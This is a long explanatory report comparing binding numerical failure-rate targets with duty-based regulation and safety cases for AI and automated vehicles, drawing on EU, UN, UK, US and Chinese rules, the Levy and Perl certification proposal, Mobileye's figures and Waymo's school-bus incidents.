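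Measuring deaths per hour has the odd effect of allowing slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. In 10 million hours, a shuttle that averages 20 km/h covers 200 million kilometres and a truck that averages 80 km/h covers 800 million, so the same criterion allows the shuttle four times as many deaths per kilometre.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, calls the footnote containing the number "merely one example" of how to use accident data, and accepts deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives. If no data exist for a truly comparable service, manufacturers can propose expert judgement or another approach to the approval authority instead of using data from a less comparable one.

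The guidance also gives reasons why a manufacturer might want a stricter figure. Accident statistics include bad drivers as well as careful ones, and the drivers in fatal accidents are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers. The public may also tolerate fewer crashes from automated vehicles than from ordinary cars. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice. But their guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer can still argue that one death in 10 million hours is enough.

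The regulation is much firmer about individual situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The regulation also sets a formula for other road users who cut in. For example, a car closing on another at 60 km/h must avoid a collision if the other car cuts in at least 1.64 seconds ahead, a gap of about 27 metres, and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

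These numbers are easier to enforce than a death rate because an inspector can stage the situation on a test track. They aren't failure rates, though. A vehicle that stops for a dummy pedestrian in ten runs out of ten could still fail once in a hundred. Manufacturers can also use different parameters if they document them and show that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk.

An amendment of March 2026 goes further for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, so the wording sets a target of zero. The approval authority checks this with a list of scenarios rather than a measured rate, and it bases the criteria for passing or failing on those scenarios and the regulation's requirements. The amendment leaves the footnote unchanged.

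### The UN rules: a safety case and an imaginary driver

In June 2026 a vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, can also fit countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neither follows the EU footnote. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. It requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but does not specify how often a system may fall short.

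Manufacturers instead have to submit a safety case, in which they define the operating domain, identify hazards, and use simulations, track tests and road trials to argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and can demand more tests. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

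Automated driving systems must still meet a relative benchmark. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the central principle as a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. A proposed amendment in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept. For example, they could model a reference driver or describe the behaviour expected of one, and no single approach would be preferred.

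The choice of which drivers to compare a vehicle with could decide whether it passes. Suppose the taxis in a city cause 10 deaths in 100 million hours, and 4 of those deaths involve drivers who were drunk, speeding or on the phone. If such drivers account for few of the hours, careful drivers cause about 6 deaths in 100 million hours. A robotaxi that causes 8 in the same number of hours is safer than the average taxi but more dangerous than a careful driver. A manufacturer free to choose its data would have a reason to prefer the comparison with the average taxi, and an assessor without a published figure would have to argue the point case by case. The forum expects to consider the guidance for adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

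Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. Countries that object, or give notice that they won't apply it yet, won't be bound by it.

The technical regulation has no automatic effect on national law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own rules. One obstacle is that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with an open-ended safety case. China is writing more detailed rules. Its representative told a UNECE working party in January that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds provisions of its own.

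### Britain's age checks: "highly effective", but no percentage

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, considered a numerical threshold for AI and decided against it. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites that show pornography to keep children out with age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. One permitted method is facial age estimation, in which a model estimates a person's age from an image. Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation wanted a number that would define "highly effective". With a number, websites would know which products they could safely buy, and Ofcom could act against a poor check without first arguing about what the words mean.

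In its January 2025 statement on age assurance, Ofcom kept to four criteria (technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness) and set no minimum scores for them. It said it might add numerical thresholds alongside the criteria later, depending on progress in testing methods, industry standards and independent research.

Ofcom's caution about testing is reasonable, because a figure such as "99% accurate" would depend heavily on the ages of the children tested. A model that wrongly lets through 1% of 12-year-olds and 20% of 17-year-olds would admit 10.5% of the children if equal numbers of each tried to get in, but about 18% if nine out of ten were 17. A provider could therefore improve its result by testing on younger children. A website can also require users to look at least 25, for example, which would keep out more 17-year-olds but force more young adults to prove their age in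 another way. A threshold would need a fixed mix of ages and a second limit on the share of adults wrongly turned away.

These are reasons to specify the test carefully, but a regulator could still set numerical limits, such as a separate one for each year of age. For now, the legal duty is binding and Ofcom can impose large fines, but each provider has to judge for itself how many mistakes are too many.

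### The EU AI Act: developers supply the figures

Under the AI Act, developers set their own test thresholds (Article 9) and declare their own accuracy figures (Article 15). If one company declares 95% accuracy for its exam-grading software and another declares 80%, both have met the duty to declare. An inspector who considers 80% too low for grading exams has no minimum in the Act to cite.

A declaration can still have consequences, because a school that buys the first product and finds that it gets one grade in five wrong can point to a specific, false statement. But this gives developers a reason to declare cautiously, or to pick a metric on which their product looks good. Article 15 partly addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

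More detail should come from harmonised standards, which the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Any threshold in it would then have considerable force without being compulsory. A general standard probably won't set a single accuracy figure, because the high-risk category ranges from recruitment software to border control. It could more plausibly specify how to choose a threshold and how large a test has to be.

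The standards have taken longer than planned, and the EU has postponed the duties they support. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until those dates, even the duty to declare an accuracy figure doesn't apply to high-risk systems.

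### US medical devices: numbers for one type of product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how a binding number can work when a product does one measurable thing. When it authorises a new type of device with low or moderate risk, it can attach "special controls" that later devices of the same type must also meet. It did this for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which it first authorised in 2018. These monitors estimate blood sugar from a sensor under the skin and can send the readings to an automated insulin pump. The controls apply to all such monitors, whether or not their software uses machine learning.

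The special controls set several accuracy limits. For readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), where low blood sugar becomes dangerous, the manufacturer must calculate the share that fall within 15 mg/dL of a reference blood measurement. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that share must be above 85%. Other limits apply to normal and high readings. The controls allow none of the most dangerous errors in the clinical data, which are readings below 70 mg/dL when the patient's blood sugar is above 180 mg/dL and readings above 180 mg/dL when it is below 70 mg/dL.

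Unlike the Chinese output test, this rule makes the manufacturer bear the uncertainty of a small sample, so a company with a mediocre sensor can't improve its chances by testing less. If the readings were independent, a manufacturer with 200 low readings would need about 179 of them (89.5%) to be close enough, while one with 2,000 would need about 1,727 (86.4%).

The FDA hasn't done the same for every AI product. Also in 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor's interpretation. Its trial had targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software exceeded both. But the special controls for this type of device require clinical performance data without stating those minimums, so competitors can use the IDx-DR decision only as a rough guide to what the FDA will accept.

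Numerical targets suit glucose monitors because a blood test gives the right answer within minutes and the possible errors lie on a single scale. Chatbots have no comparable test, and their errors can't all be measured on one scale.

The table sets these rules side by side.

| Rule | Number | Event counted | Denominator | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025, outputs | at least 90% | answer free of 31 listed risks | at least 1,000 sampled test questions | main text of a recommended standard; supports service filing |
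| GB/T 45654-2025, refusals | at least 95%; at most 5% | model refuses to answer | at least 300 questions it should refuse; at least 300 it should answer | reference method in an appendix |
| GB/T 45654-2025, data sources | at most 5% | illegal or "unhealthy" content | sampled content from one source | main text of a recommended standard |
| GB/T 45654-2025, training data | at least 96% (manual); 98% (automated) | acceptable item | at least 4,000 items; at least 10% of the data | reference method in an appendix |
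| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 10⁻⁷ | death | hour of operation | indicative; manufacturers may use other methods |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | none | unreasonable risk, compared with a competent and careful driver | manufacturer justifies its choice | binding on participating countries once in force, early 2027 at the soonest |
| Ofcom's age-check criteria | none | child or adult wrongly classified | none set | duty to be "highly effective" is binding |
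| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | developer's own | developer's choice | developer's choice | duties binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US glucose monitors, low readings | above 85%, at the lower 95% confidence bound | reading within 15 mg/dL of the reference value | readings below 70 mg/dL | binding on every device of the type |

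## The case for binding numerical targets

The US rule for glucose monitors is close to what supporters of binding targets want for AI more widely. Levy and Perl, who work in computer science and law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out a detailed proposal in April 2026. They argue that the legal framework for AI already exists but "the measuring instrument is missing".

Levy and Perl's procedure has two stages. In Stage One, a public authority sets a permitted failure rate and an input domain, meaning the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system can be expected to encounter. Developers help to describe the domain, but engineering alone can't determine the permitted rate. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in exchange for mobility and doesn't make every driver below it safe. In Stage Two, a tester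 samples the system's behaviour across the domain and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the permitted rate.

### How the test works

Stage Two relies on two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, start with one image that a neural network classifies correctly and make, say, 1,000 slightly altered copies. For each copy, the network gives every possible label a confidence score, and RoMA records the highest score that goes to a wrong label. If the wrong label wins with a score above a cut-off such as 60%, the copy counts as a failure. Levy and Katz ignore less confident mistakes because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. (Levy and Perl use the symbol δ both for this cut-off and for the permitted failure rate, which are different things.)

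Measuring the rate of very rare failures by counting them would require an enormous number of copies. RoMA instead fits a bell curve to the wrong-label scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above the cut-off. In one example, the scores averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% cut-off was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure probability of about 4%.

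This only works if the scores follow a bell curve, and they usually don't at first. RoMA tests the fit statistically, transforms the scores if they fail, and tests again. If they still don't fit, it returns no result. Levy and Katz tried it on 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Fewer than 13% produced bell-shaped scores without the transformation, but with it RoMA returned a result for about 90%.

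RoMA deals with one image at a time. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category, such as "airplane" or "pedestrian", by averaging the results for a sample of images. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, to calculate a margin of error. With 100 images per category, the test network scored between 99.52% and 99.91%, but the margin was 5 percentage points, far too wide to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

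gRoMA also skips any image that the network gets wrong before anyone alters it. The same network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, so a regulator who saw only the scores above 99% would get much too rosy a picture. A target based on gRoMA would need a second limit for ordinary errors.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates are accurate. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, compared RoMA with an exact method on networks small enough for both, and the results differed by no more than 1%. According to Levy and Perl, the exact method took hours and timed out after a day on slightly larger networks, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes. The exact method also needs access to the network's internal weights, while RoMA needs only the network's confidence scores, though many products don't show users those either.

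### Dividing a risk budget

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and treat it as a budget to divide among three causes of failure: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise as the sensor ages. Each cause has a weight for how often the car meets it. The weighted failure rates must add up to no more than the limit:

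(share of time with noise × failure rate with noise) + (share with glare × rate in glare) + (share with scratches × rate with scratches) ≤ 1 in a billion hours

Levy and Perl give sensor noise a weight of 100%, because it is present in every operating hour. They give no figures for the other two weights or the individual budgets, so the table's figures for these are invented.

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Permitted failures per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
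|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Glare | 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |
| All driving | | | 1.0 |

The budget allows the system to fail 75 times as often with a scratched lens as from noise alone, because few cars have scratched lenses. But the budget is accurate only if the weights are. If the manufacturer sold the same car in a country where drivers face glare 10% of the time, glare would contribute 0.6 and the total would be 1.3, over the limit. The list of causes also has to be complete, and this one omits pedestrians in dark clothing at night.

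Adding up the risks still improves on the car industry's usual practice. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the industry tends to make each hazard acceptable separately, and that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require anyone to quantify the whole system's net risk.

Engineers can also work backwards from a target for the vehicle to a target for one of its parts. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, did this with data from German motorways. A car needed a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to average a million hours between collisions. This limit is looser than the collision target because a perception error can cause a collision only in a critical driving situation.

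The braking example is a "structured proof-of-concept" with no measured failure rates. It shows how a regulator could write such a target, but not that any braking system could meet it.

### Why fix the number in advance

Levy and Perl mainly argue that somebody always decides how much failure is acceptable, and that without a number the decision is hidden in the design. A developer who chooses the score at which a car brakes for a possible pedestrian is trading missed pedestrians against needless stops, usually without telling anyone. With a public target, politicians and regulators would have to make that choice openly, and engineers would only have to show whether the system complies. Levy and Perl call this "explicit rather than implicit, and therefore more honest".

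Developers choose their own test thresholds under the EU AI Act, so a company that already expects its product to miss 3% of cases can set the limit at 4% and truthfully report a pass. Levy and Perl would not let a developer set its own acceptance criterion. Some developers have no numerical limit at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no quantitative risk tolerance in one company's safety framework, and no evidence that the company had consulted regulators or the public about one.

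An outside laboratory could repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate, because the failure rate, the input domain and the sampling method would all be public. The regulator wouldn't need staff who can interpret a neural network, and the company wouldn't have to hand over its weights. After an update, a tester could repeat the test and apply the same limit. Levy and Perl think a certified failure rate could also become a benchmark in liability cases, though they leave the details to others. For example, an injured pedestrian's lawyer might commission a new test of the car.

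A published limit would also make it easier to treat firms alike. When the law asks for "appropriate" accuracy, a large company with good lawyers might persuade an assessor that 80% is enough, while a small competitor fails to make the case for 85%. With a minimum of 90%, both would fail. Levy and Perl add that lobbyists would find it hard to dilute a certificate tied to public parameters. Lobbyists could still try to influence the parameters, and testing costs would burden the small company more.

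Developers can use numbers to see where spending on safety does the most good. Suppose tests of the braking system found 0.3 failures per billion hours from noise, 20 per billion hours of glare and 10 per billion hours with a scratched lens. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these contribute 0.3, 1.0 and 0.1, for a total of 1.4. Halving the failures in glare would cut the total to 0.9, within the limit, whereas eliminating those from scratches would only cut it to 1.3. A developer with only a list of hazards marked "high" or "medium" might well start with scratches, since they cause more failures than noise when they occur.

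The same reasoning applies to categories. Levy and Katz's network was nearly five times as likely to make a confident mistake on an altered picture of a cat (2.9%) as on one of a truck (0.6%), a difference that an overall average would have hidden. They suggest that a buyer of traffic-sign software might demand a high score for stop signs but accept a lower one for parking signs.

### Paperwork and benchmarks as proof

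Supporters of binding targets also object to what regulators accept instead. Levy and Perl list oversight logs, appointed officers and procedural safeguards, which they call "process proxies" for accountability.

In October 2026, the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified that Mobileye's process for developing emergency braking complies with ISO 21448, according to *Gasgoo's Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026). This standard covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a shadow. Compliance probably makes a product safer, but a car buyer can't learn from it how often the brakes will fail to act. A certificate of the kind Levy and Perl propose would put an upper limit on that rate.

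Levy and Perl don't consider benchmark scores adequate proof either, even though they are numerical. They rely on *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), in which Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each with 20 variations in wording or format that didn't change what was requested. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points across these versions, and one model's varied by as much as 20. A 5-point swing could put the same model on either side of a pass mark such as China's 90%. Stanovsky and colleagues concluded that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems".

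Perl is an author of both papers, which reach different conclusions. The earlier one denies that tests before release can establish safety, and recommends human oversight of high-risk systems, with audits of what they do in real use. The later one calls human oversight limited and prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and relies mainly on a test before release. The two are partly compatible, because Levy and Perl would test a range of variations instead of one fixed set of questions. But the objection that nobody knows which variables affect a model's output also applies to their choice of range.

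### Mobileye's proposal

Support for numerical targets also comes from industry. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, wants regulators to define what counts as a failure and then decide how often failures may happen. It suggests stating the limit as a mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it fails, and starting at roughly the level of human drivers. In an earlier version of its page, Mobileye put that level at about 500,000 miles between failures.

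Mobileye applies numerical targets differently to perception and to driving decisions. A tester can check whether there was a car ahead, and so can count perception errors, but whether the vehicle should have given way is often a matter of opinion. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest vehicle would crawl in case a child ran out, and it would block traffic. Mobileye therefore wants regulators to define "reasonable risk" for driving decisions by using parameters in its formal model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A vehicle that follows the model should never cause an accident, so the permitted number of decision failures would be zero.

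In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, chief executive Amnon Shashua explains why matching human drivers would not be enough for a company with a large fleet. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million accidents with injuries, or one in roughly 50,000 hours at an average of 10 miles per hour. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would cover 500,000 hours daily and have ten such accidents a day at the human rate. Vehicles ten times safer would still have one a day, which Shashua considers unbearable for the operator. He wants them to be at least 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would mean about one accident every 100 days.

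A legal minimum at the human level would be 1,000 times looser than the standard Shashua thinks an operator needs for its own sake. It would mainly constrain companies willing to accept more accidents. Levy and Perl's limit for emergency braking is 20 times stricter than Shashua's, although it counts failures of one function instead of injuries. Neither figure follows from the other, and a limit taken from aviation may be a poor guide to what road users would accept.

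Mobileye's leaders no longer present a high mean time between failures (MTBF) as enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, call it critical but "not sufficient", partly because human accident statistics include drivers who were drunk or texting. They would add a duty to eliminate unreasonable risk and to be open about where its boundary lies. Shashua also told Carrier Management (2024) that the MTBF should be much higher than that of human drivers once the person in the driver's seat is no longer responsible.

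Mobileye has a commercial interest in this. *Mobileye's Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists "Regulatory Validation" among the competitive advantages of its self-driving products. The report cites the company's separate camera and radar/lidar systems, which it says make validation easier, and the use of RSS by bodies writing safety standards. Mobileye also collected 34.5 billion miles of road data in 2025, so it could probably meet a demanding test more easily than a new competitor could. *Xconomy's Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reported that some observers saw RSS, when Mobileye first promoted it, as an attempt to avoid liability. If only accidents that the vehicle causes count as failures, whoever writes the rules on blame influences the failure rate.

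None of this makes the proposal wrong, and a binding limit could also apply to Mobileye's own fleet. In June 2026 the company announced that it would own and operate a robotaxi service in a US city from 2027 (Mobileye, 2026).

### What has to be true for a target to work

Regulators first need to define what counts as a failure. This is fairly easy for a braking system, because a pedestrian either was or wasn't in front of the car. It is much harder for a chatbot that gives legal advice, because two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an answer was wrong. Levy and Perl's method was built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to apply to language models.

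The domain also has to stay stable. A certificate for clear weather and light rain gives little assurance in a snowstorm. Levy and Perl accept this and would require a monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Because the safety argument then depends on the monitor too, somebody has to show how often it fails. Levy and Perl would also require a new certificate after any material update.

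Finally, the test has to be practical. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimated that using driving data alone to show that a system makes fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours would require recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year. RoMA is meant to avoid collecting that much data by extrapolating from a small sample, but the result depends on whether the bell curve still holds for events much rarer than any in the sample. Levy and Perl also warn that their error bound is conservative, so developers might have to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

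Supporters don't have to claim that every AI system meets these conditions today. Levy and Perl want researchers to publish which kinds of model and input their method works for and which it doesn't. Where it doesn't work, they would keep human oversight and provisional safeguards until better tests exist.

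## The case for duties and safety arguments in place of numbers

Levy and Perl would certify every system whose measured failure rate is within the limit, and no others. Some of their opponents could accept that a system must meet the limit, but they don't think meeting it is enough to call the system safe.

The robotaxi company Waymo shows how a low overall crash rate can coexist with a repeated safety failure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an American insurers' safety institute, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four US cities, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. In Austin, one of the four cities, the cars illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times from the start of the 2025-26 school year, about 1.5 times a week, according to a letter from the school district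 published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In one case, a student was still in the road. Five of the passes came after Waymo had told the district that new software would solve the problem.

Waymo agreed in December 2025 to a software recall to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, but refused to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). After another car illegally passed a school bus in January, Waymo told a television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. The illegal passes wouldn't have counted toward a limit on deaths or injuries per hour, because no car had hit a child.

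### Koopman's criteria

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers "safer than a human driver" only a starting point. One problem is that a comparison with the average car can make a computer driver look safer because of the car's other safety features. Suppose the average car has 10 crashes per million miles, and a new model with automatic emergency braking has 6 when a person drives it. A computer driver that has 9 in the new model has 10% fewer crashes than the average car but 50% more than a person driving the same model. Koopman and Widen (2024) call this a "risk subsidy" in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They cite an analysis in which early adopters of one driving-automation feature had an estimated 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than off.

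A good record also doesn't excuse negligence. If a driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, a court won't let them off because they've driven safely for 40 years. Koopman and Widen would apply the same standard to a computer driver. They would also count crashes that aren't the robotaxi's fault. A fleet that often brakes for no visible reason might have twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, with the driver behind at fault every time. Mobileye's proposal counts only the accidents a vehicle causes, so none of these would count as failures.

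Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, proposes eight criteria. An acceptable automated vehicle:

- causes no more harm, on several statistical measures, than comparable vehicles with human drivers
- avoids the crashes that a competent commercial driver would avoid
- doesn't substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group of road users
- has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
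- obeys the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to
- does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence
- conforms to the industry's own safety and security standards, which US law doesn't require
- doesn't make transport as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from trains and buses

A vehicle has to meet all eight, and doing very well on one can't make up for failing another. On the figures above, Waymo did well on average crashes but failed on traffic law and unresolved defects. But once a vehicle passes every threshold, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it improves further.

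Under an all-or-nothing test, a fault that had killed no one could force a fleet off the road even if the fleet was preventing many deaths, and more people could die as a result. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* argues that Waymo should have taken a narrower step, removing stopped school buses from its operating domain until it could handle them and keeping its cars away from them as far as possible.

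Several of the criteria still need numbers, since nobody can tell whether a vehicle causes "no more harm" without counting. A binding limit could be one of the eight, so Koopman's argument is stronger against relying on a number alone than against having one. Duties also fail to cover a problem that an average would reveal. As Koopman points out, US recalls deal with specific defects. If every robotaxi in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous without any specific defect that the regulator could order fixed.

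### Reasonableness

Courts have long judged whether people took enough care without setting a failure rate. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that the EU should judge the remaining risk of an AI system similarly. They take four factors from the law of negligence: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, how much a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Courts rarely put exact values on these factors and mainly look for an obvious mismatch between the risk and the effort made to reduce it.

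A regulator or court could apply the factors to Waymo's school bus problem like this:

- Any one pass is unlikely to injure a child, but the cars were making more than one a week.
- The injury could be fatal.
- Waymo could treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights show. This is one of several precautions that Koopman suggests, and it would probably cost little beyond the engineering work.
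- Some passengers would have to wait a little longer, but the service would be almost as useful.

On this reasoning, Waymo should have taken the precaution. It is less clear whether it should have stopped all service during school bus hours, since some passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers, who crash more often. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* reports that, after a Waymo crash near an elementary school, NHTSA similarly asked whether the vehicle had "exercised appropriate caution" given the place, the time of day and the children nearby.

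The chest X-ray program is a harder case. Its lower threshold finds more patients but sends about 11,000 more healthy people per 100,000 for a laboratory test. A rural laboratory that can do 20 tests a day would need about 18 months to test them all, and ill people would wait in the same queue. Using the lower threshold could therefore be sensible in a city with spare capacity but careless in the countryside, and a single national limit on missed cases wouldn't account for that difference. But two careful assessors could disagree about a town somewhere in between, and the manufacturer wouldn't know in advance which of them it would get.

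Fraser and Bello y Villarino were responding to the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, which told developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from medical device law, but the draft left out that law's limit, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, surgeons cut tissue with electrosurgical units, which use an electric current. A weaker current would be safer but might not cut.

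The history of medical device regulation also suggests that an absolute duty can backfire. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of precautions, and a later version ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop adding precautions. Some consultants advised their clients to put the cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have companies weigh costs openly while giving safety more weight, as in Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" test. They would also refuse a system whose remaining risk outweighs its benefits, even if its developer had done everything possible to reduce that risk.

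The final Act requires developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and doesn't define "acceptable". Companies will usually be the first to judge what is acceptable, and they have a financial interest in the answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI. They therefore want regulators to issue detailed guidance, with input from the people the systems affect.

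### Requiring firms to manage risk

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied for one set of performance tests, which would have to cover skin cancer detectors, film recommendations and chatbots. The systems and their uses also change faster than a regulator can rewrite its rules. Even a rule aimed at a familiar problem can fail. If the law bans developers from using race as an input, for example, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes.

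Their alternative is management-based regulation, which requires each firm to find and control the risks of its own products. The firm describes what the system is for, identifies how it could fail and whom it could harm, adopts safeguards, checks whether they work and revises the plan. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the plan and the data behind it. Coglianese and Crum suggest that such regulation might have prevented the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. An outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

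Similar rules seem to have worked elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to analyse and control their own hazards. This is decent evidence that planning duties can reduce harm. It doesn't show that they work better than numerical limits, and AI regulators may find it harder to tell whether a plan has worked than food regulators, who can count illnesses.

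Coglianese and Crum also concede that it would be reasonable to require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same performance test as any other brakes. Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking system, so both sides could accept a numerical target there. They disagree about general-purpose models, but even for these Coglianese and Crum would allow some fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

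Opponents of binding targets have other arguments, which depend on evidence about testing and about how companies respond to targets:

- Developers can't test enough before release to show that a very low failure rate is true.
- A rate may not hold in use, because conditions change and benchmark scores can be unreliable.
- Nobody can count failures in an open-ended task if experts disagree about what a good answer is.
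- Catastrophes that have never happened leave no record from which to estimate a rate.
- A good average can hide extra risk for one group of people.
- A company under pressure to meet a target may improve the measurement instead of the product.

### How a safety case works

Duties to be reasonable and to manage risk leave open how a company should show that it has done enough. One way to show this is a safety case, which UN Regulation No. 185 will require for automated driving.

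The company states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for ways the argument could fail. A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe around school buses. This simplified version is invented, but it is based on how Waymo's cars handled one of the incidents.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A reviewer's challenge |
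|---|---|---|
| The vehicle recognises a stopped school bus | tests on video of different buses, in different light | Do the tests include the buses this city uses? |
| If unsure about the bus's signals, it stops and asks a remote worker | simulations and track tests | Can it be wrong without being unsure? |
| The remote worker answers correctly | drills with staff | What happens if the worker makes a mistake? |
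| The vehicle waits until the bus turns off its signals | track tests | Can another rule in the software override this one? |

The challenge about the remote worker proved relevant in Austin on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether its signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A failure rate would have counted this as one more illegal pass, but the safety case shows which step failed. Waymo could respond by making the car stay stopped whenever its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the worker says.

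The last challenge in the table would have been useful too. In its recall notice, Waymo explained that a car could conclude that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. A reviewer who read that rule might have asked why a car should ever move for a bus that isn't going anywhere. (Koopman doubts the explanation, because many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped.)

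A safety case stays open to challenge after approval. Koopman considers the school bus incidents a "collapse" of Waymo's safety argument. The company's fixes had failed twice, and it had driven most of its 100 million miles on earlier versions of the software, so those miles were weaker evidence of the current version's safety.

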